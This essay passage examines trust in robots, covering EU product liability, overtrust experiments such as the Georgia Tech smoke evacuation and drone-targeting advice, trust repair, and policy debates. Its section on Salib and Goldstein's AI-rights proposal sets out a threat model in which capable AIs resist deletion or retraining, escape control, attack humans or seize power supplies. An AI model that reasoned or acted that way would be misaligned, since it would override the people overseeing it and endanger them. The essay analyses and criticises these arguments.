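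Taking machinery out of the AI Act only partly explains the delay. The same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI in other regulated products until the same date, so machines would probably have had to wait anyway. The critics' worry about what the new rules will contain is better founded, since nobody can yet check whether they will match the AI Act. For about eighteen months from January 2027, companies will be able to sell new robots under the Machinery Regulation without having to meet the AI Act's detailed duties on training data.

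### Who pays for the broken hip?

If the robot still drops the woman, liability law decides whether anyone has to compensate her. The European Union revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024. The revised rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and they treat software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect it introduces through an update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

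The woman would have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Showing the defect and its link to the injury could be very hard with a learned model. If the technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link, provided she shows that it is likely.

Manufacturers keep some defences, including that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, though countries can restrict this defence. It could matter a great deal for learned models, because a company might argue that no known test would have revealed the failure. In the United States, liability depends mainly on state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

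The revised directive covers injury but not a breach of privacy on its own. The woman could claim for a broken hip, but she would have to rely on other law, such as data protection law, to complain that the robot had told her daughter about the fall.

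## Why do people trust robots too much, and what corrects it?

People can watch a robot fail and still follow it a few minutes later. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) provides the best-known evidence. Engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested whether people would let a robot guide them out of a burning building. All 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it navigate badly. The engineers had expected people not to follow a robot with a bad record.

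### Following a robot through smoke

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment with 26 volunteers, mostly students. Each volunteer followed a wheeled robot to a conference room. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side and was controlled by a hidden researcher. It went to the room efficiently for half of the volunteers, but for the other half it first entered the wrong room and circled twice. Each volunteer then filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article behind a closed door, while the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.

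When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit with red lights and pointing its arms toward an exit at the back of the building. They could also have left through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs, but none of them did. In real evacuations, people often prefer to leave the way they came in, even when another exit is nearer.

All 13 people followed the robot, but with so small a sample, the same calculation as for the 3,000 lifts shows that the true rate among people who have seen the robot go wrong could be as low as 79%, which would still be most of them.

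The engineers then tried harder to discourage 16 more volunteers from following the robot. Ten saw it break down or stand immobilised. During the emergency, it pointed the other six to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. According to Gizmodo, two of the six squeezed past a couch into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left through the marked exit. Robinette told R&D World that, of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three took the marked exit. Together, these figures imply that nine of the ten people with a broken or immobilised robot still followed it.

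Following the robot was plainly a mistake only in the dark room condition, and six people are too few to estimate how common that mistake is. In the main experiment, the robot pointed to a real exit. Gizmodo fairly objects that volunteers could have assumed the robot knew where the fire was, so following it may have been reasonable even though they ignored its record.

The volunteers may also have doubted that there was a fire. In *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a talk on the project, Wagner reports that they gave the emergency low scores for realism. Students know that a university won't let researchers put them in real danger, and someone who thinks the smoke is fake risks nothing by following the robot. The experimenters had already asked the volunteers to follow the robot once, so following it again may have seemed like part of the experiment. However, they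 told the researchers that they trusted the robot. Few had noticed the exit sign, so some may have just looked at the brightest thing in the hallway. None of the conditions replaced the robot with a person or an illuminated arrow, which would have shown how much of the effect was specific to robots.

### Doubting the robot and obeying it anyway

Wagner's talk also describes an experiment by Serena Booth and other researchers that avoids one of these problems, because the participants didn't know they were in an experiment. A robot asked students to let it through a secure door shortly after they had received a security warning. When it had an excuse for being there, 80% opened the door. In interviews afterwards, 15 students said they had considered that the robot might be carrying a bomb, but 13 of them had let it in.

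*Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues) summarises an experiment by Salem and others in which people carried out most of a robot's odd requests, even ones that damaged property or leaked information. When the robot behaved erratically, people rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were just as willing to do what it asked. It is hard to call that trust. Some of what researchers call overtrust may instead be politeness, curiosity or an assumption that someone had planned the situation. Giving these people a more accurate opinion of the robot wouldn't change much, since their opinion of it was already low.

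Simulated evacuations produce different results from the staged fire. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner reports an online experiment in which a robot led people to a meeting room and later offered to lead them out of the building. Some participants had seen the robot make a mistake on the way in, and some saw a crowd running in the opposite direction.

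| What the participant had seen | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No mistake and no crowd | 75% |
| An earlier mistake | 60% |
| A crowd running the other way | 45% |
| Both | Under 12% |

The mistake alone reduced the share of people who followed the robot by 15 percentage points. The drop was more than twice as large when people could also follow a crowd. People may discount a robot's bad record mainly when they have no obvious alternative. This may help explain the Georgia Tech result, because a volunteer alone in a smoky hallway had little else to guide them.

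However, the participants in the simulation were in no danger, and Wagner writes that physical experiments have only partly confirmed his group's simulations. A convincing fake fire is hard to stage, and someone who panics could get hurt. As a compromise, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023) built a virtual-reality setting, which they describe in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*.

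### Random advice about whom to kill

In a later pair of experiments, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, eight greyscale pictures appeared briefly, each with a symbol marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. One picture then returned without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could change the answer, and then chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children.

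| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, mostly at a university laboratory | 423, online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people who had just heard the robot disagree did worse than if they had tossed a coin.

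The robot's physical presence made no difference in the first experiment, where participants gave way to a life-sized humanoid as often as to a projection of it. Holbrook and colleagues cite earlier research that did find an effect of presence, with people more willing to throw books in the trash when the robot suggesting it was in the room. Human likeness had a small effect in the second experiment. People changed their identification in 67.9% of cases when a talking humanoid disagreed, 68.9% when a talking machine without a human shape did, and 65.1% when the machine gave its verdicts only in a text box. Conversation may therefore have added three or four percentage points, with no further increase from a humanlike body.

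Participants had more reason to defer to the robot than the figures suggest. Their average confidence was about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who deferred had been less confident (49) than those who did not (66). Someone who thinks she is guessing should take advice from anything that does better than guessing. Random advice is also hard to detect in this situation. If a person were guessing, a perfect robot would disagree with her half the time, as often as the random one did.

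The participants mistakenly assumed that the robot was good at the task. It had told them it could be wrong, and they never learned whether any answer was correct. Yet in the second experiment they rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. People who thought the robot more intelligent also deferred to it more often, which suggests that they trusted it and weren't only obeying it. The participants were not soldiers and the task was very unlike real targeting, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a drone crew would defer.

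### Three quiet weeks

Trust can also become excessive gradually while nothing goes wrong. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, asked 110 people to imagine going on safari for 28 days and leaving their cat with a feeding robot. Each day they chose between a jungle trip, with pictures and interesting facts, and a boring drive to a village where they could check on the cat. The robot worked for three weeks. In the fourth it failed on three consecutive days, and 58% of the cats died.

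Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 5.0 before the trip to 7.2 after one week and 7.8 after three. Checks fell from 3.2 to 2.3 a week. The cat could survive two and a half days without food, so checking every second day would have saved it, but by the third week the average participant was checking much less often.

People who check a robot less often also learn less about its reliability. Participants saw no feeding results on jungle days, so the average person checked only about eight times in three weeks. By the rule for failure-free lifts, eight successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 31%. Participants' trust grew partly on jungle days, when they had no new evidence.

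The cat was imaginary, and some people may have taken more risks with it than they would with a real one. They said they would have behaved much the same in real life, but that is weak evidence of what they would do. Still, the pattern is plausible for the old woman. In the first week, she might check that the sling is properly fastened before every lift. After a year of safe lifts, she may not check at all, even though the fastening may have worn.

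### Why a robot seems better than it is

*Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) summarises research in which robots that started well tended to keep people's trust, while early errors led to a persistent decline. A robot that became unreliable after a good start also lost more trust than one that had been consistently poor. Similarly, Ullrich and colleagues found that participants who had read favourable reviews of the feeding robot trusted it less after it failed than those who had read bad ones (2.98 against 3.87).

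This seems to conflict with the Georgia Tech experiment, where early errors made no difference. The Georgia Tech engineers suggest that time pressure explains the difference, and that the robot became an authority figure in the emergency. Their evidence is that people in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. But those simulations differed from the staged fire in other ways, including the absence of a physical robot, so time pressure is still only a reasonable guess. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that people in danger may also be glad to share responsibility with someone or something else.

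Appearance and advertising can create trust before a robot has done anything. Pagliarani and colleagues cite experiments in which cute faces made robots seem more trustworthy, and others in which fictional robots raised people's expectations of real ones. Wagner's talk describes a survey of parents whose children have movement disorders, in which 55% expected their child to climb, jump or run in a robotic exoskeleton. Salespeople can encourage such expectations. Ullrich and colleagues recount a crash in China in which the driver of a partially automated Tesla had believed the car could drive itself. Other customers said that sales staff had taken their hands off the wheel during demonstrations.

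A robot can also gain trust by paying attention to people. Manor and colleagues had 80 students search an outdoor area for cubes that would help them decipher a code, taking turns with a robotic dog that a hidden researcher controlled. The dog was either good or bad at finding useful cubes, and either attentive or aloof. The attentive dog followed the student around, did a "happy dance" when she found a useful cube and lowered its head when she didn't.

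Next, the dog indicated an answer to each of nine visual puzzles before the student solved it. The researchers had said that the dog was still learning, and it was wrong on five. Students who had searched with an attentive but incompetent dog followed its wrong answers about as often as students whose dog had been competent. Those whose dog had been both aloof and incompetent followed its wrong answers less often. In interviews, 68% of the students with the attentive, incompetent dog expressed high trust in its abilities, compared with 30% of those with the aloof, incompetent one. One student with an attentive dog said it had made him feel he could count on it, although it wasn't always right.

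With only about 20 students in each group, the difference in behaviour was of borderline statistical significance, but the difference in questionnaire answers was much clearer. Heron and Lau found a similar pattern with their puzzle-solving robot. People trusted it more when it offered encouragement and help unprompted, but they weren't reliably better at solving the puzzles. That pilot study was small, and dropouts disrupted its random assignment.

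Manor and colleagues suggest that a warehouse robot could keep workers' trust despite occasional errors by being attentive, for example by leaning toward them and gesturing cheerfully. This recommendation is worrying because a cheerful gesture doesn't make the arm any less likely to hit someone, and a worker who would otherwise have stepped back may stay within reach. Attentiveness helps if it comes from sensing that also makes the robot safer, for example if the robot detects the old woman wincing and stops lifting. If engineers add it only for effect, her trust depends less on how well the robot lifts.

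### What an apology can repair

Most research on repairing trust is concerned not with overtrust but with people giving up on a useful robot after one error. Wagner's group studied this in simulated office evacuations with more than 1,600 participants. After leading people along a roundabout route, the robot apologised, promised to do better or explained its mistake. One explanation was that it had trouble seeing the room but had since fixed its camera, and another was that its programmers had given it the wrong map. In some versions, the robot gave information about the emergency, such as "This exit is closer."

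Apologies and promises could restore trust, but their timing mattered. In one comparison, 23% of people trusted the robot when the message came soon after the mistake, and 70% did when it came as they were deciding which way to go. Messages didn't help if they had no content or appeared too briefly for people to consider them.

The robot was no better a guide at 70% than at 23%. A robot can be programmed to say that its camera has been repaired whether or not anyone repaired it, so the statement gives people no good reason to change their minds. A statement such as "The other exit is blocked" is more useful, at least when someone can check it. Methods for repairing trust can therefore also produce overtrust. They are appropriate when the fault is gone or when people have overreacted to it.

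Naderi and colleagues measured how much trust a physical robot could regain after failing, using the four-legged machine that worked with 30 students on mock construction jobs. In each of two tasks, the robot first succeeded, then failed, and then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. When it delivered bricks, average trust on a scale from 0 to 100 fell from 76.5 after the success to 57.0 after the failure, and rose to 65.6 after the apology. The robot regained 44% of the lost trust in this task and 38% in the other, where it counted bricks and reported the number.

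After the apology, some parts of trust recovered more than others. In the delivery task, ratings of the robot's warmth recovered to the high 70s, while ratings of its competence recovered only to the low 60s. This makes sense, because a robot can apologize politely without being able to do its job. But every student received the apology, so it is unknown how much trust would have returned without one.

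An apology should become less effective with repetition, since each new failure is evidence against the last promise. This experiment offers only hints about that. Among the 12 youngest students, the gain from an apology faded during a short pause, before the robot had failed again. The five students with the most negative attitudes to robots trusted this one even less after it apologised in the delivery task. The difference between 44% and 38% doesn't show an effect of repetition, because the tasks differed and the researchers varied their order. Pagliarani and colleagues also cite research showing that trust recovers slowly after bad experiences, and that a run of errors also affects it, particularly near the end of an interaction.

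An old woman might reasonably forgive her robot if it pinches her arm once and apologises, but if this happens every week, she needs a technician to repair it.

### Remedies and their measured effects

Researchers have proposed many ways to match people's trust to what a robot can do, but they have tested fewer, often only in simulations.

| Remedy | Status | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Showing people a failure beforehand | Tested by Ullrich and colleagues | Initial trust of 3.5 instead of 6.5 out of 10, but no clear change in how often people checked |
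| Making the robot less humanlike and less talkative | Tested by Holbrook and colleagues | People gave way in 65% of cases instead of 68% |
| A second source of guidance that contradicts the robot | Tested in Wagner's simulation, using a crowd | After an earlier mistake, under 12% followed instead of 60% |
| Making people think before they see the advice | Tested with meal-planning software | Less overtrust in that task |
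| Signals of uncertainty | Recommended by Pagliarani and colleagues | None reported |
| Supervised first sessions that reveal the robot's limits | Proposed by Pagliarani and colleagues | None reported |

The advance warning in the cat experiment was a short video of the robot preparing food badly. It lowered people's trust at first, but after one good week they trusted the robot almost as much as people who had seen a good video (6.8 against 7.6). Of the people who saw the bad video, 52% lost their cat, compared with 64% of those who saw the good one. That difference could easily be chance, although with 110 participants the experiment could also have missed a real benefit. Direct experience of failure lowered trust much more, to an average of 3.4 in the fourth week, but by then many of the cats were dead.

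Matching a robot's looks to its abilities is good advice, but the drone experiment suggests that it won't do much by itself. Even the machine that had no face and communicated through a text box persuaded people to change their minds roughly two-thirds of the time. Pagliarani and colleagues cite evidence that people are less disappointed by a robot when its makers set expectations low. That benefits owners and makers, but it doesn't show that people stop relying on the robot at the right moment.

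Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive advice, or giving advice only on request. But participants in their experiments had already committed to an answer before the robot responded, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Advice on request might work better, because people who feel sure would never hear the robot's opinion, but nobody has yet shown that it does in decisions like these.

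The crowd had the largest effect, but a crowd can be wrong. An independent check would apply the same idea more dependably. For example, a separate sensor under the old woman's mattress could warn her if the sling is carrying her weight unevenly. No experiment described here has tested such a sensor, and she might come to trust it too much as well.

A general warning that a robot can make mistakes doesn't seem to be enough to prevent overtrust. People trusted robots too much despite such a warning in both Holbrook's experiment, where the robot gave it, and the robotic dog experiment, where the researchers did. Neither experiment included a group without the warning, so its effect is unknown. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend more specific signals, including movements that show what a robot can't do and clear notice when it is uncertain. They caution that how a robot presents its confidence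 affects how people use it. The Georgia Tech engineers similarly want a malfunctioning guide robot to tell people to stop following it. Penn State's *CAREER* project aims to develop evacuation robots that help people judge how far to trust them.

All these signals require the robot to detect its own limits. A robot that has mistaken a dark storeroom for an exit will probably report high confidence. Uncertainty signals can help with failures the robot has been designed to recognise, but people may then take the absence of a warning as proof that nothing is wrong.

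Supervised first sessions don't depend on the robot in this way. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that drivers of partly automated cars now learn what the system can't do by watching it fail in the first few drives. They propose that owners instead experience a robot's limits in structured sessions before using it alone. For the lifting robot, a nurse could load the sling with sandbags, fasten one strap badly, let the woman watch the load tip, and then have her practise stopping the lift.

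To judge whether a session had worked, the trainer would need to measure more than an increase in the woman's caution. Pagliarani and colleagues borrow two measures from Lee and See. "Resolution" is how well a person's trust reflects differences in ability, for instance between a robot that successfully grasps objects 60% of the time and one that does so 90% of the time. "Specificity" is whether a person trusts the right function at the right moment. After the session, the woman should accept a lift when the straps are tight and refuse one when a strap is loose; refusing both would mean the session had only frightened her.

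One session may not be enough, since a few uneventful weeks in the cat experiment largely erased the effect of the bad video. Watching a load tip in her own bedroom might make a stronger impression than a video did, but that is untested. The robot's behaviour will also change as parts wear and software is updated, while the woman may still judge it by what she saw on the first day. A care service could repeat the sandbag exercise every few months and after any update that affects lifting. It could also measure how often she checks the straps between sessions, which would be better evidence than asking whether she trusts the robot.

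## What is the case for making trust the goal?

Some writers want designers and governments to make trust between people and machines a goal in itself, because societies depend on trust. This is a more ambitious aim than teaching one person to trust one robot by the right amount. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers makes one of the fullest arguments for it.

### Keeping to the right

People usually think of trust as a result of morality: someone behaves well, so others can count on her. Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, reverses this and treats morality as a means of producing trust. His argument has five steps:

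1. Societies gain resources when their members cooperate, and the members benefit too.
2. Cooperation requires trust, because anyone who cooperates is vulnerable to a partner who doesn't.
3. Agents that maximise only their own reward exploit this vulnerability. Others then stop trusting, and cooperation collapses.
4. Societies prevent this with social norms, which for Kuipers include morality, law and mere conventions.
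5. Robots are starting to work among people as drivers and carers. Designers must therefore make them follow social norms and earn trust by showing that they do.

Kuipers uses traffic as an example. Until the early twentieth century, people could drive anywhere on the road. If they still did, everyone would have to go slowly, and there would be jams and crashes anyway. Once nearly everyone keeps to the right, traffic is faster and safer for everyone. Similarly, people who can trust strangers not to rob or kill them spend much less on protecting themselves.

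The traffic example shows that cooperation is beneficial, but it doesn't show that cooperation needs much trust. A driver has nothing to gain by keeping left when everyone else keeps right, so even selfish drivers would follow the rule. Trust matters more for norms that someone could gain by breaking, and Kuipers illustrates these with the Prisoner's Dilemma. If two prisoners both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, he goes free and the other serves four years. If both testify, each serves three. A prisoner serves one year less by testifying, whatever his partner does, so two selfish prisoners both testify and serve six years between them instead of the two they would serve by staying silent.

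People can also cooperate without trust if they have some other protection. For decades, factories built cars with robots that they kept behind fences. If a nurse stands by the bed at every lift, the old woman has less need to trust her robot, but then the robot saves the nurse hardly any time. So the second step is too strong, and a more defensible version is that trust makes cooperation much easier.

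The gains from cooperation don't always reach everybody, either. Kuipers mentions the film *Robot & Frank*, in which a care robot tries to keep an old man active and ends up helping him return to his career as a jewel thief. The two cooperate well, but the jewels' owners lose out. Kuipers uses the story to show what a robot without moral constraints might do, but it also shows that trust between a robot and its owner can harm other people.

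The third step depends on the situation. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish players betray each other. But suppose they may meet again, and each will testify in every later round once betrayed. With Kuipers's prison terms, staying silent is then at least as good for a selfish player as testifying if the chance of another round is one in three or higher. Kuipers knows that repetition can support cooperation, but considers such models too simple for real life, where people face many different situations rather than the same game over and over.

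He also accepts that an agent could maximise something better than its own reward, such as everybody's welfare, although this is hard to program. In a later essay, *Trust and Cooperation*, he calls a well-formulated game-theory model a powerful and valuable tool. The danger comes from what an agent maximises and how crudely it models the world, not from maximising itself. For a care robot, the first thing to check is what its maker wants. A robot designed to maximise subscription renewals could exploit the old woman's loneliness without having any selfish desires.

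### How a robot would earn trust

Kuipers thinks social norms are too complicated for engineers to write down as a short list of rules. He proposes that robots learn them from cases, each of which records a situation, an action, its result and a judgement of whether this was good or bad. In an emergency, the robot quickly finds similar cases and adapts what worked. Later, when there is time, it evaluates its choice and stores a new case. A car could learn this way that a child may follow a ball into the road, and slow down before any child appears. Kuipers thinks this kind of foresight matters more than the popular question of whether a self-driving car should hit a pedestrian or sacrifice its passengers, because that choice would rarely arise.

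A car would earn trust in ordinary traffic by obeying the law, signalling its intentions and taking turns. It wouldn't need to be a true moral agent that can take responsibility for its actions. Kuipers points out that a robot wouldn't care about losing its place in society, so for now the threat of exclusion can only influence the people who design, make or own it.

Good behaviour in ordinary situations is only limited evidence of good behaviour in rare ones, just as a year of safe lifts is little evidence about a one-in-a-thousand failure. Kuipers replies that cars with the same ethical knowledge provide evidence about one another, so people could learn quickly whether to trust them. That is true, but the cars would also all make the same mistakes because of their shared knowledge.

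Social norms are also harder to follow when they conflict. Kuipers sets aside differences between societies, but norms can conflict within one society too. When the old woman asked her robot to keep quiet about her fall, respecting her wishes conflicted with getting help, and a designer told only to make the robot follow social norms wouldn't know which to put first.

The weakest part of the argument is the link between deserving trust and receiving it. Kuipers cites the Georgia Tech experiment in which people followed a robot through smoke after watching it go wrong. If people will trust a robot that hasn't earned it, their trust is poor evidence that a robot deserves it. Kuipers gives good reasons to build robots that follow social norms, but these aren't reasons to increase trust in whatever robots are on sale.

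### The cost of refusing help

A more practical argument for trust is that people who don't trust a good robot miss out on what it could do for them. Moon, Collins and their co-authors call trust crucial if people are to adopt social robots at home and at work. In 2020, the European Commission similarly called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake" of AI.

Refusing a robot's help can be a serious mistake or very sensible, depending on how often the robot fails. Suppose again that getting up is worth 1 to the old woman, that a broken hip is worth −1,000, and that without the robot she would stay in bed. If the robot fails once in 10,000 lifts, each lift is worth about 0.9 to her on average, so refusing it for a year is as bad for her as losing 328 mornings. If it fails once in 500 lifts, each lift is worth about −1 on average, so refusing it for a year is as good for her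 as gaining 366 mornings.

Kuipers thinks self-driving cars would make driving much safer, and notes that 94% of car crashes are associated with driver error. If he is right about safety, people who refuse to use them are taking a needless risk. But the 94% doesn't measure how many crashes a machine would prevent, because a machine might have failed in the same situation, and it could cause other crashes that a human would have avoided.

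Researchers have found that people are reluctant to use robots more often than they have measured whether this reluctance does harm. In the surgery experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people preferred a human surgeon to an equally accurate robot. A patient loses nothing by this preference if an equally good human surgeon is available just as soon. If the human surgeon had a six-month waiting list, the preference would delay her operation, but the experiment didn't offer that choice.

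Most of the other evidence concerns software. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for trusting an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) reviews research on AI in public services and reports conflicting results. In one American experiment, people accepted that an algorithmic judge might be quicker and cheaper but trusted it less than a human judge and were less willing to bring it a case. In another study, on forecasts of world events and reoffending, people gave more weight to advice from algorithms than from humans, including experts. The study closest to the old woman's situation asked Japanese people about nursing-care plans prepared with AI. More of them preferred these plans to ones made without AI when told that a human was still involved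 in the decision.

Laux and colleagues find no conclusive evidence that people are generally averse to algorithms. They also note that people from groups with a history of facing discrimination may have good reason to distrust signals that others accept. Undertrust therefore probably deprives some people of useful robots, but these studies did not measure how many people are affected or how much they lose. The argument also applies only to good robots, so it gives designers a reason to make those robots' safety easy to verify, but not to make doubtful robots more charming.

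### Contracts with machines

Kuipers asks how people could trust robots. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein ask how people and machines could come to count on each other. They discuss future AI systems, with or without bodies, that are about as capable as humans, plan ahead and have some goals that people don't share. These systems might be strong enough to escape human control, but they could not fight humans without risk. A robot that only lifts people out of bed is very different from these systems.

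Under current law, an AI system is property, and its owner may delete or retrain it at will. A company would want to replace a system that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. The system can't achieve its goals once it has been deleted, so it has a reason to resist. Because police and governments would probably help the owner, it also has a reason to disable humans in general. Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players and give them these invented payoffs:

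| | AIs attack | AIs don't attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans don't attack | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma. Attacking a peaceful opponent brings a payoff of 5,000 instead of 3,000, and attacking an aggressive one brings 1,000 instead of nothing. Both sides therefore attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

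Salib and Goldstein think that threatening AIs with punishment wouldn't help much, because a system that already expects deletion has little more to fear. Giving AIs a right not to be shut down wouldn't work well either. Humans would gain by withdrawing the right later, especially if they expected AIs to grow stronger, so AIs would have no reason to trust it. The two sides couldn't rely on a peace treaty either, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

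Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make ordinary contracts. An AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could order compensation if either side broke the agreement. AIs would also need the right to own property, so they could keep what they earned, and the right to sue anyone who damaged them. Salib and Goldstein would not give them rights to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve their own abilities, because these could quickly upset the balance of power. Companies might not want to build an AI that keeps some of its earnings. AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) discusses whether they could do so profitably.

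In the model, each completed deal earns each side 3. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a successful surprise attack. Trade is then worth more than war, as long as both sides expect it to continue.

That condition is more demanding than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less, and say that including it would generally just require more deals. But discounting can also make peace impossible in their model. If trade has a fixed chance of ending after each deal, the average total is 3 divided by that chance, which exceeds 5,000 only if the chance is below 0.06%. If the chance is higher, no number of planned deals is enough.

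Each side also needs some confidence in the other. As Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, contracts turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which cooperation is best if the other side cooperates but attacking is best if it attacks. Suppose each side chooses once between attacking and trading, long-term trade is worth *V*, and *q* is the chance that the other side will trade. Trading is then the better choice if

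*q* > 1,000/(*V* − 4,000).

If trade is worth 5,001, each side has to be 99.9% sure that the other won't attack. If it is worth 10,000, which takes about 3,300 deals, being 17% sure is enough. So contracts still require some trust, but long and profitable trade greatly reduces how much each side needs. Salib and Goldstein add that the legal rights themselves could help, because granting them would signal that humans intend to cooperate.

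The evidence offered for a link between trade and peace comes from humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review of studies on trade and war between countries found that about twice as many linked trade with peace as found the opposite. This is encouraging, but trade does not guarantee peace, since Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. People on both sides of these conflicts also needed food, shelter and safety, whereas AIs may have very different needs.

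### When people have nothing to sell

A more serious objection is that trade protects the weaker side only while it has something to offer. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but think humans could remain useful for a long time, even to AIs that do every job better. They give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but would lose $500 of work, so she pays a slower accountant, Betty, $300 to do it. Betty has what economists call a comparative advantage. In the same way, an AI that wanted to spend all its computing power finding prime numbers might pay humans to maintain its servers.

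This works only if the AI is short of something humans don't need. Humans can live without computer chips, so an AI short of chips could gain by employing people. But humans need energy, and Salib and Goldstein write that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

Critics doubt that human work would stay valuable even in the better case. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that AI would do many jobs better as well as faster, and few patients would choose a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee anyone a living. Alice will pay Betty up to $500 for the tax return, which isn't enough if Betty needs $600 to survive.

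In an online discussion with the same title as the paper, *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply cited comparative advantage and "cost disease", the tendency of slow, labour-intensive services to take up a growing share of the economy as other goods become cheaper. These effects might keep people in work, but they wouldn't stop AIs from owning most of the land and factories.

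The model also treats humanity as a single player, which hides what would happen to particular people. The old woman can't maintain servers, and she may have little to sell to anyone. Even now, her safety depends on people who care about her and on laws that protect her whether or not she is useful or can pay. If AIs kept the peace only with useful trading partners, humanity as a whole might do well while people like her did not.

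Property could also help an AI become so powerful that it no longer needed humans. Salib and Goldstein would therefore make its rights conditional on not using its wealth to increase its ability to harm people. They argue that rights would at worst delay a conflict that was coming anyway, but this assumes that conflict is practically certain without rights. If people could keep such systems under control, or decide not to build them, giving them property might create a new danger.

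Even if the plan succeeded, the result wouldn't be trust in Baier's sense, because neither side would need any goodwill. Self-interest may be enough for peace, but only while both sides benefit from trade.

### Trustworthy AI as European policy

In the European Union, trust in machines is already an official aim. In 2019 a 52-member expert group advising the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which describe trust as the "bedrock of societies". The guidelines cover both software and the AI inside robots, and define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Their seven requirements are human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, accountability, and concern for social and environmental well-being. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes the guidelines as the backbone of the approach to trustworthiness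 in the EU's AI Act, although the Act leaves some of what they inspired voluntary.

The case for making trust the goal is partly economic. Laux and colleagues explain that policymakers hope people will trust AI if it seems trustworthy, and will then use it more, which would bring economic and social benefits. Under this plan, more trust counts as success.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks trust is the wrong goal. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* (Ho and Caals, 2024) summarises her view that there is little point in asking about trust without asking about trustworthiness. People need evidence that someone is honest, competent and reliable so that they can decide whether to trust them. If the old woman refuses a robot because its lifting motor slips, a campaign for more trust has failed, but the woman has judged correctly by O'Neill's standard.

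A supporter of the European plan could answer that trustworthiness isn't enough, because a safe robot does no good if everyone avoids it. O'Neill's view allows for this, since it requires evidence that people can use. People who can't judge the evidence themselves need inspectors who also deserve trust.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, attacked the phrase "trustworthy AI". In an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he calls the idea "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also accuses companies of "ethics washing", which AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* explains as keeping an ethical debate going to delay or prevent laws. According to AlgorithmWatch, the final guidelines mention possible long-term risks, such as artificial consciousness, only in a footnote.

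Metzinger thinks better of the guidelines than these phrases suggest. He said he wasn't proud of the compromise, but that it was still the best text of its kind in the world. In an interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021), he called the basic European idea exactly right and described how ethically trustworthy technology could help Europe compete with the United States and China.

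His complaint about the phrase is close to Ryan's argument that people can only rely on machines. Defenders have two replies. The first is that people can trust more than other individuals. Ho and Caals point out that someone who trusts a hospital expects it to have up-to-date procedures, but also expects the staff to care about patients and follow those procedures faithfully. They argue that trust can extend to AI systems in a similar way. The comparison works better for the people and rules around a robot than for the robot itself, since the hospital's staff are the ones who care. The second reply is that the guidelines would require much the same things under another name, because proper oversight and privacy controls make a robot better either way.

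The charge of ethics washing is partly out of date because the EU passed a binding law, though it has since postponed some of the law's main duties.

### Acceptable to whom?

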